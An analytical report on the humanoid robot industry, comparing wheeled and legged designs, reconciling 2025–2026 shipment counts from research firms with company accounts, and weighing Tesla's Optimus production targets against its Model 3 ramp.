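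Wheeled robots that stay upright without active balancing don't have a complete set of rules either. ISO was preparing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, but the text was only a working draft. These robots are easier to make safe, though, because they can stop without falling over.

Companies can sell balancing robots despite the lack of a standard. Some already work at industrial sites, where a fence can keep people away from them. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility, wrote that regulators and customers already accept this approach, and that 24 months was a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely work outside the fence. Brooks answered, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." But a fenced robot loses much of the advantage of a human shape because it can't share a corridor or workbench with people. *International Robotic Safety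 Conference 2025* (2025) lists missing standards among the most often mentioned barriers to large-scale use, because customers bear the risk of injury and damage when a robot falls.

### What a maker saves without legs or fingers

Like Galbot, AgiBot puts human-like arms on a wheeled base, and it also sells bipeds. AgiBot (2025) lists the joints of its wheeled G2, and RBTX's *AGIBOT G2 Technical Datasheet* gives its battery capacity. The numbers for the legged A2 are less reliable because they come from two online listings, Robots in Life's *AgiBot A2* and ChipSilicon, which disagree about the robot's hands.

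| | Legged AgiBot A2 | Wheeled AgiBot G2 | Fixed industrial arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints | About 40 | 26 without hands | Usually 6 |
| Precision gear sets | 20–40 in a typical humanoid | About 22, if the wheels need none | About 6 |
| Hands | Five-fingered, 6 to 19 joints | Grippers, or optional hands | Gripper or suction cup |
| Weight | 69–85 kg | 185 kg | Varies widely |
| Battery | 700 Wh, 2–3 hours | 1,652 Wh, about 4 hours | None |
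| Safety standard | Committee draft | Working draft | Published |
| Listed price | $100,000 | $135,000 for the stronger G2 Max | Usually tens of thousands of dollars |

Bipeds usually have six joints in each leg. The G2 instead has a folding lift with two joints, according to AgiBot, and a base with four. Removing the legs removes the robot's strongest actuators, which a walking machine needs to support its whole weight on one leg at every step. The G2 still needs a flexible waist to bend and reach, so the number of joints falls less than one might expect.

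Leaving out the fingers removes more joints than leaving out the legs. RobotShop lists the G2 with 26 joints, or about 50 with optional dexterous hands. Finger joints are much smaller than leg joints, but they are hard to build and wear out quickly. AAP reports that AgiBot's simple OmniPicker gripper can last a million cycles. If it closed every 30 seconds for 19 hours a day, it would reach a million in about 14 months. A busy factory would therefore have to replace even a simple gripper regularly, but that costs far less than replacing a hand with 20 motors.

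Wheels also don't seem to save much energy. The wheeled G2 draws about 410 watts on average, and the two-legged A2 about 230 to 350. The G2 runs longer because its wheeled base can carry a heavy battery that would make a biped harder to balance. A fleet of robots like the G2 would therefore need more than twice as much battery capacity as the same number of A2s.

These savings don't show up clearly in prices. Humanoid.Guide's *G2 Max* lists that wheeled robot at $135,000, more than the legged A2, though the directory marks the entry as unverified and the G2 Max can lift heavier loads. Unitree's small bipeds sell for far less than either. At today's volumes, strength, computing and the maker's profit margin probably affect the price more than legs do.

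### The robots that factories already make

The sceptics' best evidence is the number of non-humanoid robots people already buy. The table combines the IFR's industrial-robot figures with its service-robot figures, as published by LiveNews.co.nz.

| Kind of robot | Sold or installed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Consumer robots, mainly for housework | Almost 34.2 million |
| Industrial robots | More than 600,000 |
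| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 |
| Full-size humanoids for commercial work | About 7,000 |

The service-robot numbers come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are probably higher. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million warehouse robots, most of them low, wheeled machines that carry shelves or packages. A company that Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

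These volumes show that factories can produce mobile robots with sensors and batteries by the tens of millions when customers want them, and that customers will buy robots that don't look human or even have arms. But a robot vacuum cleaner has a few cheap motors and does one job on a flat floor, so its sales are poor evidence of how fast anyone could make a machine with 22 precise joints.

Industrial arms are a closer comparison, but that industry is small when measured in joints. At six joints each, 600,000 arms contain 3.6 million joints, enough for about 120,000 humanoids with 30 joints each. Growth is also slow. The IFR expects installations to rise about 7 percent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 would put the young humanoid industry well ahead of the arm industry, which has been selling to factories for sixty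 years.

Existing sales also show little demand for general-purpose robots of any shape. Most industrial robots do one job for years. Rethink Robotics, another company that Brooks founded, sold only thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories around the world. These had human-like features but no legs, so leaving out the legs was not enough to create a mass market.

### The case for a human shape

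Figure's chief executive argues that the alternative to one humanoid is millions of types of robot, each for its own task. A single design would allow much longer production runs and therefore cheaper parts, but different robots can also share parts made in long runs. Carmakers put the same engine in several models, and a robot maker could fit the same arm to a walking body, a wheeled base or a workbench. AgiBot's catalogue already includes the A2-W, a wheeled relative of the A2.

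Another argument for humanoids is that they could be easier to train. Figure, in an announcement that Brooks quotes, says a humanoid can learn directly from everyday videos of people because it sees and moves much as a person does. If that works, it is a good reason to build human-like arms and hands and to put cameras at head height, but a weaker reason to add legs, since a wheeled robot with a human-like upper body could learn to fold shirts from the same videos.

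Legs are most useful where there are steps, and they may become cheap. According to Robust AI's *The Myth Buster*, Brooks doubts that the price of robots for moving loads will fall exponentially, because they could perhaps become only twice as efficient. He seems to confuse energy efficiency with manufacturing cost. A robot that uses just as much electricity can still cost much less to make if its parts are moulded, as many of Figure's now are.

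Legs are most useful in homes, many of which lack the flat floors and lifts found in most factories and warehouses. Bank of America expects most humanoids to end up in homes, but a robot that falls there could land on a child, and the new industrial safety standard will not apply.

### How much the shape affects the date

Replacing legs with wheels would change what the fleet looks like much more than when it arrives. Denain and Rivière's estimate that the world's suitable gear sets could supply 500,000 humanoids a year can be adjusted for a wheeled design:

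500,000 × 30 ÷ 22 = about 680,000 robots a year

If a humanoid uses 30 gears, the middle of their range, and a G2 uses about 22, the same supply of gears would make 36 percent more G2s than humanoids. An industry that doubled its output every year would grow by that much in about five months.

Safety might make a larger difference, because a company that could put wheeled robots beside its workers in 2027 would not need to wait for a safety standard for bipeds in 2028, or for a biped that meets it. In flat workplaces, wheels could bring large sales forward by a year or two. Robots for homes with stairs would still need legs or some other way to climb.

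Hands matter far more to the date because every general-purpose robot needs them, or something that does the same work. If Brooks is right that robot hands will still be poor after 2036, wheeled robots will also be unable to do most of the jobs in the banks' forecasts, and buyers would choose special-purpose machines for many of those jobs. The world could then have hundreds of millions of robots by 2050 but only a small general-purpose fleet. If simple grippers turn out to be good enough for much warehouse and factory work, as they already are for some of it, a large general-purpose fleet could arrive while human-like hands are still in the laboratory.

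Brooks also expects growth to be slow even after the technology works. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he argues that hardware takes decades to spread and that companies underestimate the work of expanding supply chains and customer support. His example is the self-driving car, which he first heard described in 1987. Waymo, the leading American operator, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

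Brooks says, though, that he failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. He calculates that the number of launches grew by 38 percent a year for eight years, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology. If robot output grew at that rate from about 50,000 in 2026, it would reach a million a year in about 2035, five years after XPeng's target.

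## How many humanoid robots have been made and who bought them

The five views disagree about how many robots customers want, whether suppliers can make enough precision parts, how cheap a robot can become, how fast a new industry can grow, whether materials and energy will run short, and whether China or the United States will build the most robots. Demand is the easiest to check, because customers have already received tens of thousands of humanoids.

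Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research data in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counterpoint counted 16,000 in all of 2025. Few were made before then. The research firm Interact Analysis estimates that world production in 2024 was fewer than 2,000 (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid robot production surges*). The total by the end of September 2026 was therefore about 55,000, or perhaps 60,000 including robots built but not shipped.

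### Why the counts differ

Other totals are much higher. An official at China's industry ministry said in October that Chinese production had exceeded 40,000 by the end of June and should pass 100,000 this year (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). Two Chinese industry bodies, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance and the Committee of 100, also published first-half totals above those of most private research firms.

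| Counter | 2025 | First half of 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | About 7,000 | | Full-size robots for commercial and professional use |
| Omdia | About 13,000, later 15,000 | | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 | "Installations" in 2025, shipments in 2026 |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 16,400 | 19,100 | Shipments |
| IDC | About 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 | Shipments |
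| Interact Analysis | Over 20,000 | | Production |
| Frost & Sullivan | 35,000 | 36,000 | Sales, including small, wheeled and pre-programmed models |
| Frost & Sullivan, narrow count | | 6,000 | Sales of full-size humanoids with "embodied intelligence" |
| Application Alliance | | Over 30,000 | Shipments by Chinese makers |
| Committee of 100 | | Over 40,000 | Shipments from China |
| China's industry ministry | | Over 40,000 | Production in China by the end of June |

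Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint Research have similar estimates for the first half of 2026. Both rank the same five makers in the same order and give Unitree 31 percent of the market. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global credits AgiBot with 8,400 robots and Unitree with 5,900. Counterpoint's figures are 9,700 and just over 7,000. Counterpoint's total for all makers is 2,900 robots higher, and AgiBot and Unitree account for about 2,400 of that difference.

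IDC's total is higher for a different reason. It counted just over 8,600 robots from AgiBot and only about 5,000 from Unitree (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). That leaves about 11,400 from all other makers, more than twice as many as Counterpoint (5,300) or Smart Analytics Global (4,800) counted. China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, so IDC may have found more of the small ones.

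Frost & Sullivan's figure of 35,000 humanoids for 2025 is higher than these counts mostly because of one company, UBTech. Frost & Sullivan credited it with nearly 13,840 humanoids that year, but UBTech delivered only 1,079 full-size ones. Counting only those for UBTech lowers the world total to about 22,000, close to Interact Analysis's figure for production.

For the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports Frost & Sullivan totals of 36,000 robots overall and 6,000 full-size robots with embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls a body. Only about one robot in six resembled the machines in the banks' long-range forecasts. Definitions of "full-size" vary. IDC requires a height of at least 1.5 metres, according to Zhang in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*, while the IFR sets the line at 1.4 metres. By IDC's definition, only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped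 in 2025 were full-size (CGTN, 2026).

Omdia raised its estimate of 2025 humanoid robot shipments when better information came out. Its first count, in January 2026, was roughly 13,000, according to Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Unitree then announced that it had shipped over 5,500, about 30 percent more than Omdia had estimated for the company, according to Jiemian's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. Omdia's later total was around 15,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. Correcting Unitree's number would account for about 1,300 of the 2,000 increase.

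Estimates can also differ over whether to count robots that makers use themselves. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), Counterpoint attributed nearly 5 percent of 2025 installations to Tesla, which would be almost 800 robots. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most. Tesla was not selling Optimus to anyone, so Counterpoint was presumably counting robots inside Tesla's own buildings.

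The ministry's figure of 40,000 is the hardest to interpret. It covers robots built, not shipped, but unsold stock probably cannot explain the whole gap between it and Counterpoint's 22,000 shipments. Unitree built about 18 percent more humanoids than it shipped in 2025. If every maker did the same in the first half of 2026, they built about 26,000 robots, still far fewer than 40,000.

The starting date might explain the rest of the difference. The official gave the 40,000 figure alongside the number of models China had developed by the end of June, more than 400, which is clearly a running total. If the production figure is also a running total, it fits the private counts well. Chinese makers built about 20,000 humanoids in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Interact Analysis, and shipped 19,000 to 21,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint.

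On the other hand, the Committee of 100 gave the same number for shipments in the first half alone, as Tao and Zhang reported. That would also make the ministry's forecast more plausible. If 40,000 robots shipped in the first half, reaching 100,000 for the year would take 60,000 in the second, an increase of 50 percent. If only about 20,000 shipped in the first half, it would take 80,000 in the second, four times as many. Counterpoint's third-quarter shipments were about 45 percent above the average for the first two quarters, far short of a fourfold rise. At the third-quarter rate, Counterpoint's total for the year would be about 54,000.

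The ministry is therefore probably using a much broader definition than Counterpoint, one that could include small and pre-programmed models, as Frost & Sullivan's does. If so, much of the apparent sixfold growth from Counterpoint's 16,000 for last year to the ministry's 100,000 for this year would come from the difference in definitions.

### What company accounts confirm

Unitree sold 5 humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024, according to its prospectus, as reported in Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Subtracting these from the three-year total of 5,632 leaves 5,217 for 2025. The revenue figures in Zhang (2026), *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*, come from the same prospectus.

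| Year | Humanoids sold | Revenue from humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 2.97 million yuan |
| 2024 | 410 | 107 million yuan |
| 2025 | 5,217 | 868 million yuan |

The 2025 revenue comes to about 166,000 yuan per robot, almost exactly the average price that Unitree disclosed separately, so the unit sales and revenue are consistent. But the 5,217 robots sold are at least 280 fewer than the "over 5,500" that Unitree said it had delivered to end customers. Sales in earlier years are too small to explain the difference. Most likely, some robots delivered late in the year had not yet been recorded as sales. The difference is about 5 percent, which is small compared with the disagreements between research firms.

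Unitree's 2026 accounts can help check outside estimates for this year. Its revenue was 1.817 billion yuan in the first nine months and 665 million in the third quarter, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), which leaves about 1.15 billion for the first half. At the average 2025 price, the 7,000 humanoids in Counterpoint's count would alone have brought in slightly more than that. Unitree also sells four-legged robots, which supplied about two-fifths of its revenue in 2025.

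Sales of cheaper models could explain the conflict. If humanoids brought in half of Unitree's first-half revenue, as they did last year, Counterpoint's 7,000 robots would have sold for an average of about 83,000 yuan each, half of last year's average price. IDC's 5,000 would have averaged about 115,000 yuan. Unitree sells small humanoids at low prices, so Counterpoint may be right, but the accounts fit IDC's lower estimate more easily.

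UBTech's results fit Counterpoint's count better. Counterpoint gave the company 4.4 percent of first-half shipments, or about 970 robots, and UBTech reported selling 921 full-size humanoids. Counterpoint must have left out nearly all of UBTech's small models, although it includes those of Unitree and AgiBot, so its total covers full-size robots and only some companies' small ones.

AgiBot's figures come from company statements, which have not been scrutinized as a stock-market prospectus would be. Global Times reported that co-founder Peng Zhihui put first-half revenue at close to 2 billion yuan, compared with 1.05 billion for all of 2025. Dividing each figure by outside estimates of AgiBot's shipments gives slightly more than 200,000 yuan per robot. This consistency makes the figures slightly more credible, although some of the revenue may come from products other than humanoids.

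AgiBot's shipments also nearly match its production. Its estimated shipments for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to about 14,900, and it finished its 15,000th robot in June. A maker growing that fast would normally have more than a hundred finished robots in stock, on loan or in its own laboratories. AgiBot may have built more robots in June after the 15,000th, or the shipment figures may include robots that it still controls.

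AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September, so it added about 5,000 in roughly three months, no faster than in the first half of the year. To ship the 40,000 to 50,000 it forecast for 2026, it would need about 25,000 to 35,000 more in the last quarter, five to seven times as many as it built in the third.

### What the buyers do with them

Counterpoint Research and Smart Analytics Global agree on how many robots makers shipped but give almost opposite accounts of how they are used. According to Counterpoint, entertainment, data production and research accounted for more than 60 percent of first-half shipments. Service and guidance, which includes shops and reception desks, accounted for about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent, and warehousing and logistics 5 percent. Smart Analytics Global put more than 70 percent in "industrial and commercial" applications, up from about 50 percent a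 year earlier.

Service, manufacturing and warehouse robots make up 37 percent of Counterpoint's total, or about 8,100 robots. Smart Analytics Global's 70 percent is about 13,400. These figures differ by more than 5,000 robots, which is more than the difference between the firms' overall totals, so the firms must be classifying some of the same robots differently.

Robots that perform at events are a likely source of the difference. A company that rents out dancing humanoids is a commercial customer, but its robots work in entertainment. Both percentages could be right if Smart Analytics Global sorts robots by who buys them and Counterpoint sorts them by what they do.

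Unitree's sales support this explanation. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports that 73.6 percent of the company's humanoid revenue came from research and education. If those buyers also took 73.6 percent of the 5,900 Unitree robots that Smart Analytics Global counted, about 14,800 robots from all makers would remain, and 90 percent of them would have to be industrial or commercial. AgiBot made more than half of those 14,800, and Chinese rental companies rely heavily on its small X2 for performances. Reaching 90 percent is hard without counting the rented X2s as industrial or commercial.

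However, TechRepublic's account of the research describes manufacturing, logistics and warehousing as the main route to commercial scale, and mentions performance separately. The two breakdowns can't be fully reconciled without knowing how Smart Analytics Global classifies robots rented out to dance, so its 70 percent isn't necessarily the share of humanoids doing factory or warehouse work.

IDC's figures are closer to Counterpoint's. Koetsier reports that 69 percent of first-half shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. The other 31 percent is about 7,700 robots, similar to Counterpoint's 8,100 in services and industry.

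The trend is better for the makers than the current level. IDC's total rose 432 percent in a year, from about 4,700 robots, and the share outside those four kinds of place rose from 16.2 to 31 percent. Shipments for more practical uses therefore grew about tenfold, from about 760 to 7,700, while total shipments grew a little over fivefold. Small starting numbers make fast growth easier, but demand clearly no longer comes only from research budgets and stage shows.

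More of the recent growth seems to have come from shops and public places than from factories. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes most of the third-quarter increase in shipments to retail, theme parks and public venues. At one park in Zhuhai, an AgiBot robot demonstrates a tea ceremony. A robot like that has a paying customer, but much of its value comes from attracting visitors, who may lose interest when humanoids become common.

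Unitree has a similar mix of customers outside the laboratory. Between 50 and 70 percent of its commercial humanoids guide visitors around companies or work at reception, according to Live in the Future, an analysis of the prospectus. In the March 2026 draft, which saranormous (2026) published in English, Unitree lists research, application development, teaching, cultural performance and "intelligent services" as the main uses of its humanoids, but not factory work.

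Even fewer robots did productive work in 2025. Wang estimates that buyers put about 10 percent of that year's robots, or roughly 2,000, to real-world use, mostly in small trials. Frost & Sullivan counted 700 robots in production work. Neither estimate is evidence that factories are already replacing many workers with humanoids.

### Rental, public money and related buyers

A rental robot is counted as one shipment, however many customers use it. If a hundred event organisers each wanted a humanoid for three days a year, one robot could in principle serve them all. Rental therefore lets many people try a robot without creating much demand for new ones, and a rental company that overestimates the market can suddenly stop buying. In factories, where each robot might work every day, renting would reduce a customer's risk but not the number of robots needed.

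Users' acceptance of rental and subscription doubled in a year, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Makers are building their own rental businesses. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint Research describes Sharebot as AgiBot's version of the rental model and expects more platforms devoted to managing and maintaining leased robots.

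Another unusual customer is the data-collection centre, where people repeatedly guide robots through tasks and record the movements to train control software. The company Leju has robots in several of these centres. Data production supplied 22 percent of the world's humanoid revenue in 2025, second only to entertainment at 26 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. The centres buy robots for training because robots cannot yet do enough useful work. If the training succeeds, these purchases could lead to much larger sales, but the centres themselves do not need hundreds of millions of machines.

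Public money pays for some of these robots. IDC lists government data centres among their main destinations, and Wang considers Chinese government support the main reason for the rapid expansion in 2025. According to Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, Morgan Stanley found that state-owned companies placed many of that year's Chinese orders, which totalled more than 2 billion yuan (295 million dollars). By comparison, IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue in 2025 at about 440 million dollars.

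State buyers can still have uses for robots, such as inspecting power stations. They can also support an industry for years while its products improve. But their orders are weak evidence of what private employers would pay for, and a change in policy could quickly cut those orders.

Some private buyers also have reasons beyond the robot's usefulness. Wang writes that most trials in 2025 depended on subsidies, strategic investment or supply-chain partnerships. A parts maker might buy its customer's robots to win more orders, and an investor might arrange trials at companies it owns. The American maker 1X, for example, has agreed to supply companies owned by its investor EQT. Accounting rules exclude sales between companies in the same group from the group's published revenue, but a sale to a supplier or small shareholder normally counts in full, so readers cannot identify these sales from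 the total alone.

Exports are somewhat better evidence of independent demand, since foreign buyers such as universities have no duty to support Chinese industry. IDC's figures imply that customers outside China took about 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Chinese customs recorded more than 10,000 exports of "intelligent biomimetic robots" in the same period, according to China Daily, but that category probably includes four-legged robots. Wang found that overseas buyers in 2025 also wanted humanoids mainly for academic research and entertainment.

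Order figures are also uncertain. Unitree said its 2025 orders exceeded the 5,500 robots it shipped, but didn't say by how much. UBTech's 2026 plan calls for 5,000 Walker S robots, and Counterpoint's count of first-half deliveries implies that at least 4,000 of them were undelivered at midyear. Customers could still delay or cancel some of those unless their contracts prevent it.

Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* called the growth of 2025 "largely supply-driven". The firm expects companies to face more pressure to merge from 2027, especially those that expanded before proving that customers wanted their robots. That seems reasonable. Makers have found buyers for about 55,000 humanoids, but most of those buyers wanted to study, display or train them, and that kind of demand cannot absorb a million a year.

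### How to check an announced number

In June 2026 Chan reported that Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, had about 1,000 orders and expected to be able to deliver 5,000 robots within the year.

| Question | Matrix Robotics |
|---|---|
| What kind of robot is it? | A humanoid about 1.7 metres tall, with hands capable of fine movements |
| Does the number describe capacity, output, shipments or orders? | The 5,000 is capacity, and the company made it conditional on orders |
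| What period does it cover? | 2026, which was already five months old |
| How many has the company built? | A few hundred |
| How many have customers ordered? | About 1,000, a fifth of the capacity |
| Are the orders binding? | Not stated |
| Who are the customers? | They include coffee chains and hotels, which the company did not name |
| Do the customers have ties to the maker or the state? | Not stated |
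| Has anyone outside the company checked it? | The orders figure came from the founder, at a trade show |
| What would the number mean in money? | 5,000 robots at 99,000 dollars each would cost 495 million dollars |

IDC estimates that all the world's humanoid makers together had revenue of about 440 million dollars in 2025. A headline about 5,000 robots could easily give the impression that Matrix had promised to exceed that in a single year, but it had not. In June, a count of world output should have included a few hundred robots from Matrix. If its orders were firm and it delivered them all on time, the figure for the year would be about 1,000.

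## Tesla Optimus as a test of car-making methods

Tesla plans to build more robots than any other carmaker, and those plans can be compared with its long record of production targets for cars. Its first Optimus line occupies space where it used to build two car models, so the line's progress tests the claim that car factories could quickly switch to making robots.

### Targets and results since 2021

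Elon Musk announced Optimus in August 2021, with a dancer in a robot costume on stage, and promised a prototype for the following year. Tesla showed one in September 2022. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 robots that year, and that it would probably fall short but would build several thousand. The target became 5,000 for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026. According to Longport, Tesla gave up on the 2025 target mainly because of trouble with the design of the hand.

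| Stated | Target | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Prototype in 2022 | Met |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026 | Deliveries now expected around the end of 2027 |
| Early 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 | Missed: outside estimates range from a few hundred to about 800 |
| Early 2025 | 50,000 robots in 2026 | Out of reach |
| April 2025 | One million a year by 2029 or 2030 | Not due |
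| October 2025 | Start of mass production by the end of 2026 | Early production announced in October |
| September 2026 | More than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Not due, and no output disclosed |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week, in a year or more | Not due |

Tesla has not published output figures for 2026, but some have leaked. According to a report in The Information, summarised in Lambert (2026), *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Even if it had built 1,000 a week from the start of August, it would have only about 22,000 by the end of December.

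The date for deliveries to other companies also keeps slipping. In July 2024 the target was the middle of 2026, about two years away. In October 2026 it was the end of 2027, 14 months away. The first deliveries were therefore only about ten months closer after 27 months of work.

### The position after the third quarter of 2026

Tesla stopped building the Model S and Model X at Fremont in early May 2026 and moved workers and engineers from those cars to the robot programme. The capacity table in Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed Optimus sites in California and Texas as under construction. By 21 October, Tesla had announced that production had begun in California. The changeover took less than six months, slightly faster than the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière estimate for refitting an American car-assembly plant.

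Full output is much further off. Tesla calls the present stage an "Early Ramp" and still gives no capacity figure for it, according to *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk told investors most of the million-a-year line was in place, but that the line would need at least a year, possibly longer, to reach about 20,000 robots a week. That is one robot every 30 seconds, day and night. If the line now makes 400 a week, a reasonable reading of "several hundred", it is running at 2 percent of its design rate.

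On 3 December Musk told shareholders to expect a useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, but didn't promise a million robots that year, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He also said Optimus could reach homes in about a year, which is hard to reconcile with his October remarks that the first outside customers would be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work. 易 reports that he also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

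The second site, near Austin, Texas, is for a later version called Optimus 4 and has a long-term target of ten million robots a year. Construction began in late March 2026, and most of the main steel frame was up by September, according to Zhou's *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (2026). A finished building would not put the target within reach. At Fremont, which had its building from the start and most of its equipment by October, the remaining problems are with the robot and its parts.

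Tesla pays for all this mostly from its car business, whose profits are falling. Third-quarter net income fell 43 percent from a year earlier, while research and development spending rose 69 percent. The company also cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, and did not say which projects would get less.

### What a carmaker can reuse

Tesla already designs electric motors and the power electronics that control the current they draw from a battery. A robot needs smaller versions of both at every joint. Battery cells are easier to carry over from cars to robots. One million packs the size of Figure 03's would hold 2.3 gigawatt-hours, about a sixth of the capacity of the storage batteries that Tesla installed for electricity customers in the second quarter.

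The robot's computer also comes from the car business. Tesla plans to put its new AI5 chip, which has roughly ten times the computing power of the present one, in Optimus around April 2027. Tesla builds nearly two million cars a year, so making a million robots as well would increase the number of computers it needs by about half, assuming one per machine. Musk thinks outside suppliers won't be able to make enough chips for Optimus in the long run and wants to build a chip factory, the Terafab, which is not due to reach volume production until late 2028. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC have meanwhile invested in more capacity, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of Tesla's July investor call.

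Tesla's casting experience carries over only partly. The company knows how to design moulds and make sound metal parts quickly, but the giant presses that form a car's underbody are no use for making a robot's forearm. Its experience of laying out production lines carries over better. Tesla makes almost all the production equipment for Optimus itself, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026) reported Musk's claim that some of Tesla's new gear-cutting methods were more than ten times as productive as existing ones while holding tolerances of a few thousandths of a millimetre. These methods could be the most valuable thing Tesla brings to the industry if they work at volume, but so far Musk's claim is the only evidence for them.

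Tesla's experience with cars helps least in managing suppliers. When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from companies that had made them for decades. Musk said on the July call that for Optimus "there is no supply chain" and that everything on the robot was new. Tesla has to persuade suppliers to develop parts that have no other buyer, or make the parts itself. It has plenty of practice auditing and negotiating with suppliers, and according to Zhou it has been inspecting Chinese ones for robot parts. But The Information's sources said that some suppliers could not maintain quality as volumes grew.

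The robot's hand has no equivalent in a car. Its fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant use, and Musk noted that human skin heals while a robot's does not. A Tesla engineer mentioned custom gears whose reliability was still a concern. Musk wants to be sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. If robots lasted only a month, a line making a million a year could sustain a fleet of only about 83,000.

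### Why the weakest part sets the rate

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and a robot with 9,999 of them can't leave the factory. Output therefore depends on whichever part is scarcest:

robots per week = the lowest value, across all parts, of (weekly supply ÷ number needed per robot)

Suppose suppliers deliver enough motors for 5,000 robots a week and enough batteries for 8,000, but Tesla can make only 600 usable hands. Each robot needs two, so the line builds 300 robots. Doubling the supply of motors would not raise output. If Tesla could make more usable hands, output would rise until the next-scarcest part limited it, which is one reason production often grows in jumps.

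Having many new parts makes this worse. If Optimus had 1,000 different parts and each was independently available in 99.9 percent of weeks, Tesla would have all of them in only 37 percent of weeks. Manufacturers normally keep spare stock to guard against shortages, but this is risky while engineers are still changing the design, because a change to the finger joint can make a warehouse of gears useless. Ford's bomber plant lost months to design changes in the Second World War, and Tesla plans at least one more large change, the new chip, while it is increasing production.

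Gears could be the next limit after hands. One million Optimus robots would need 14 million strain-wave reducers (compact precision gear sets), six times what the world now makes, according to 量子位's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台* (2026), an account of the December meeting. A shareholder seems to have raised the point, and Musk answered that Tesla was inventing new ways to make gears. If the figure is right, the world's entire current output of these reducers would be enough for only about 3,200 robots a week.

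### The first 10,000 to 20,000 robots are for training

Tesla trained its driving software on data from millions of customers' cars. No similar fleet of robots exists, so Tesla plans to build its own, called Optimus Academy. The robots will first learn from recordings of people, including factory workers, paid demonstrators and people in internet videos. They will then practise tasks repeatedly, in simulation and in the real world, and the software will learn from their successes and failures. Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this.

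At 400 robots a week, Tesla would take about six months to build 10,000 and nearly a year to build 20,000. At 1,000 a week, it would take 20 weeks to build 20,000. Tesla could therefore keep everything it makes until well into 2027, even if no customer wanted one. Its August rate was already about the same as that of AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, which added some 5,000 robots in three months. Tesla could therefore soon rank among the world's largest producers without selling any robots. AgiBot's rate also makes it hard to defend Musk's remark in December that no direct rival could mass-produce robots.

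The academy is a sensible investment if practice is what the software lacks. But Tesla is building these robots for its own use, so the number it builds depends on its training budget, not on what a robot's work is worth to an employer. According to Lambert's September report, most of the robots built so far are used for testing, training and data collection. Those in Tesla's factories do specific pre-programmed jobs in supervised areas. Tesla intends to sell a later version, which must first pass stricter durability tests. Revenue from Optimus would be better evidence of demand, but Tesla's accounts show none yet.

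### The Model 3 ramp of 2017 and 2018

The closest precedent in Tesla's history is the Model 3, its first mass-market car. Production began in July 2017. The following month, Tesla told shareholders that it would reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year and 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. The figures below come from its shareholder letters and production reports of the time.

| Date | Promised | Achieved |
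|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | Just over 1,500 cars | 260 cars |
| End of 2017 | 5,000 a week | 793 in the last seven working days |
| End of March 2018 | 5,000 a week, later cut to 2,500 | 2,020 in the last seven days |
| End of June 2018 | 5,000 a week | 5,031 in the last seven days |
| During 2018 | 10,000 a week | About 4,700 a week on average in the last quarter |

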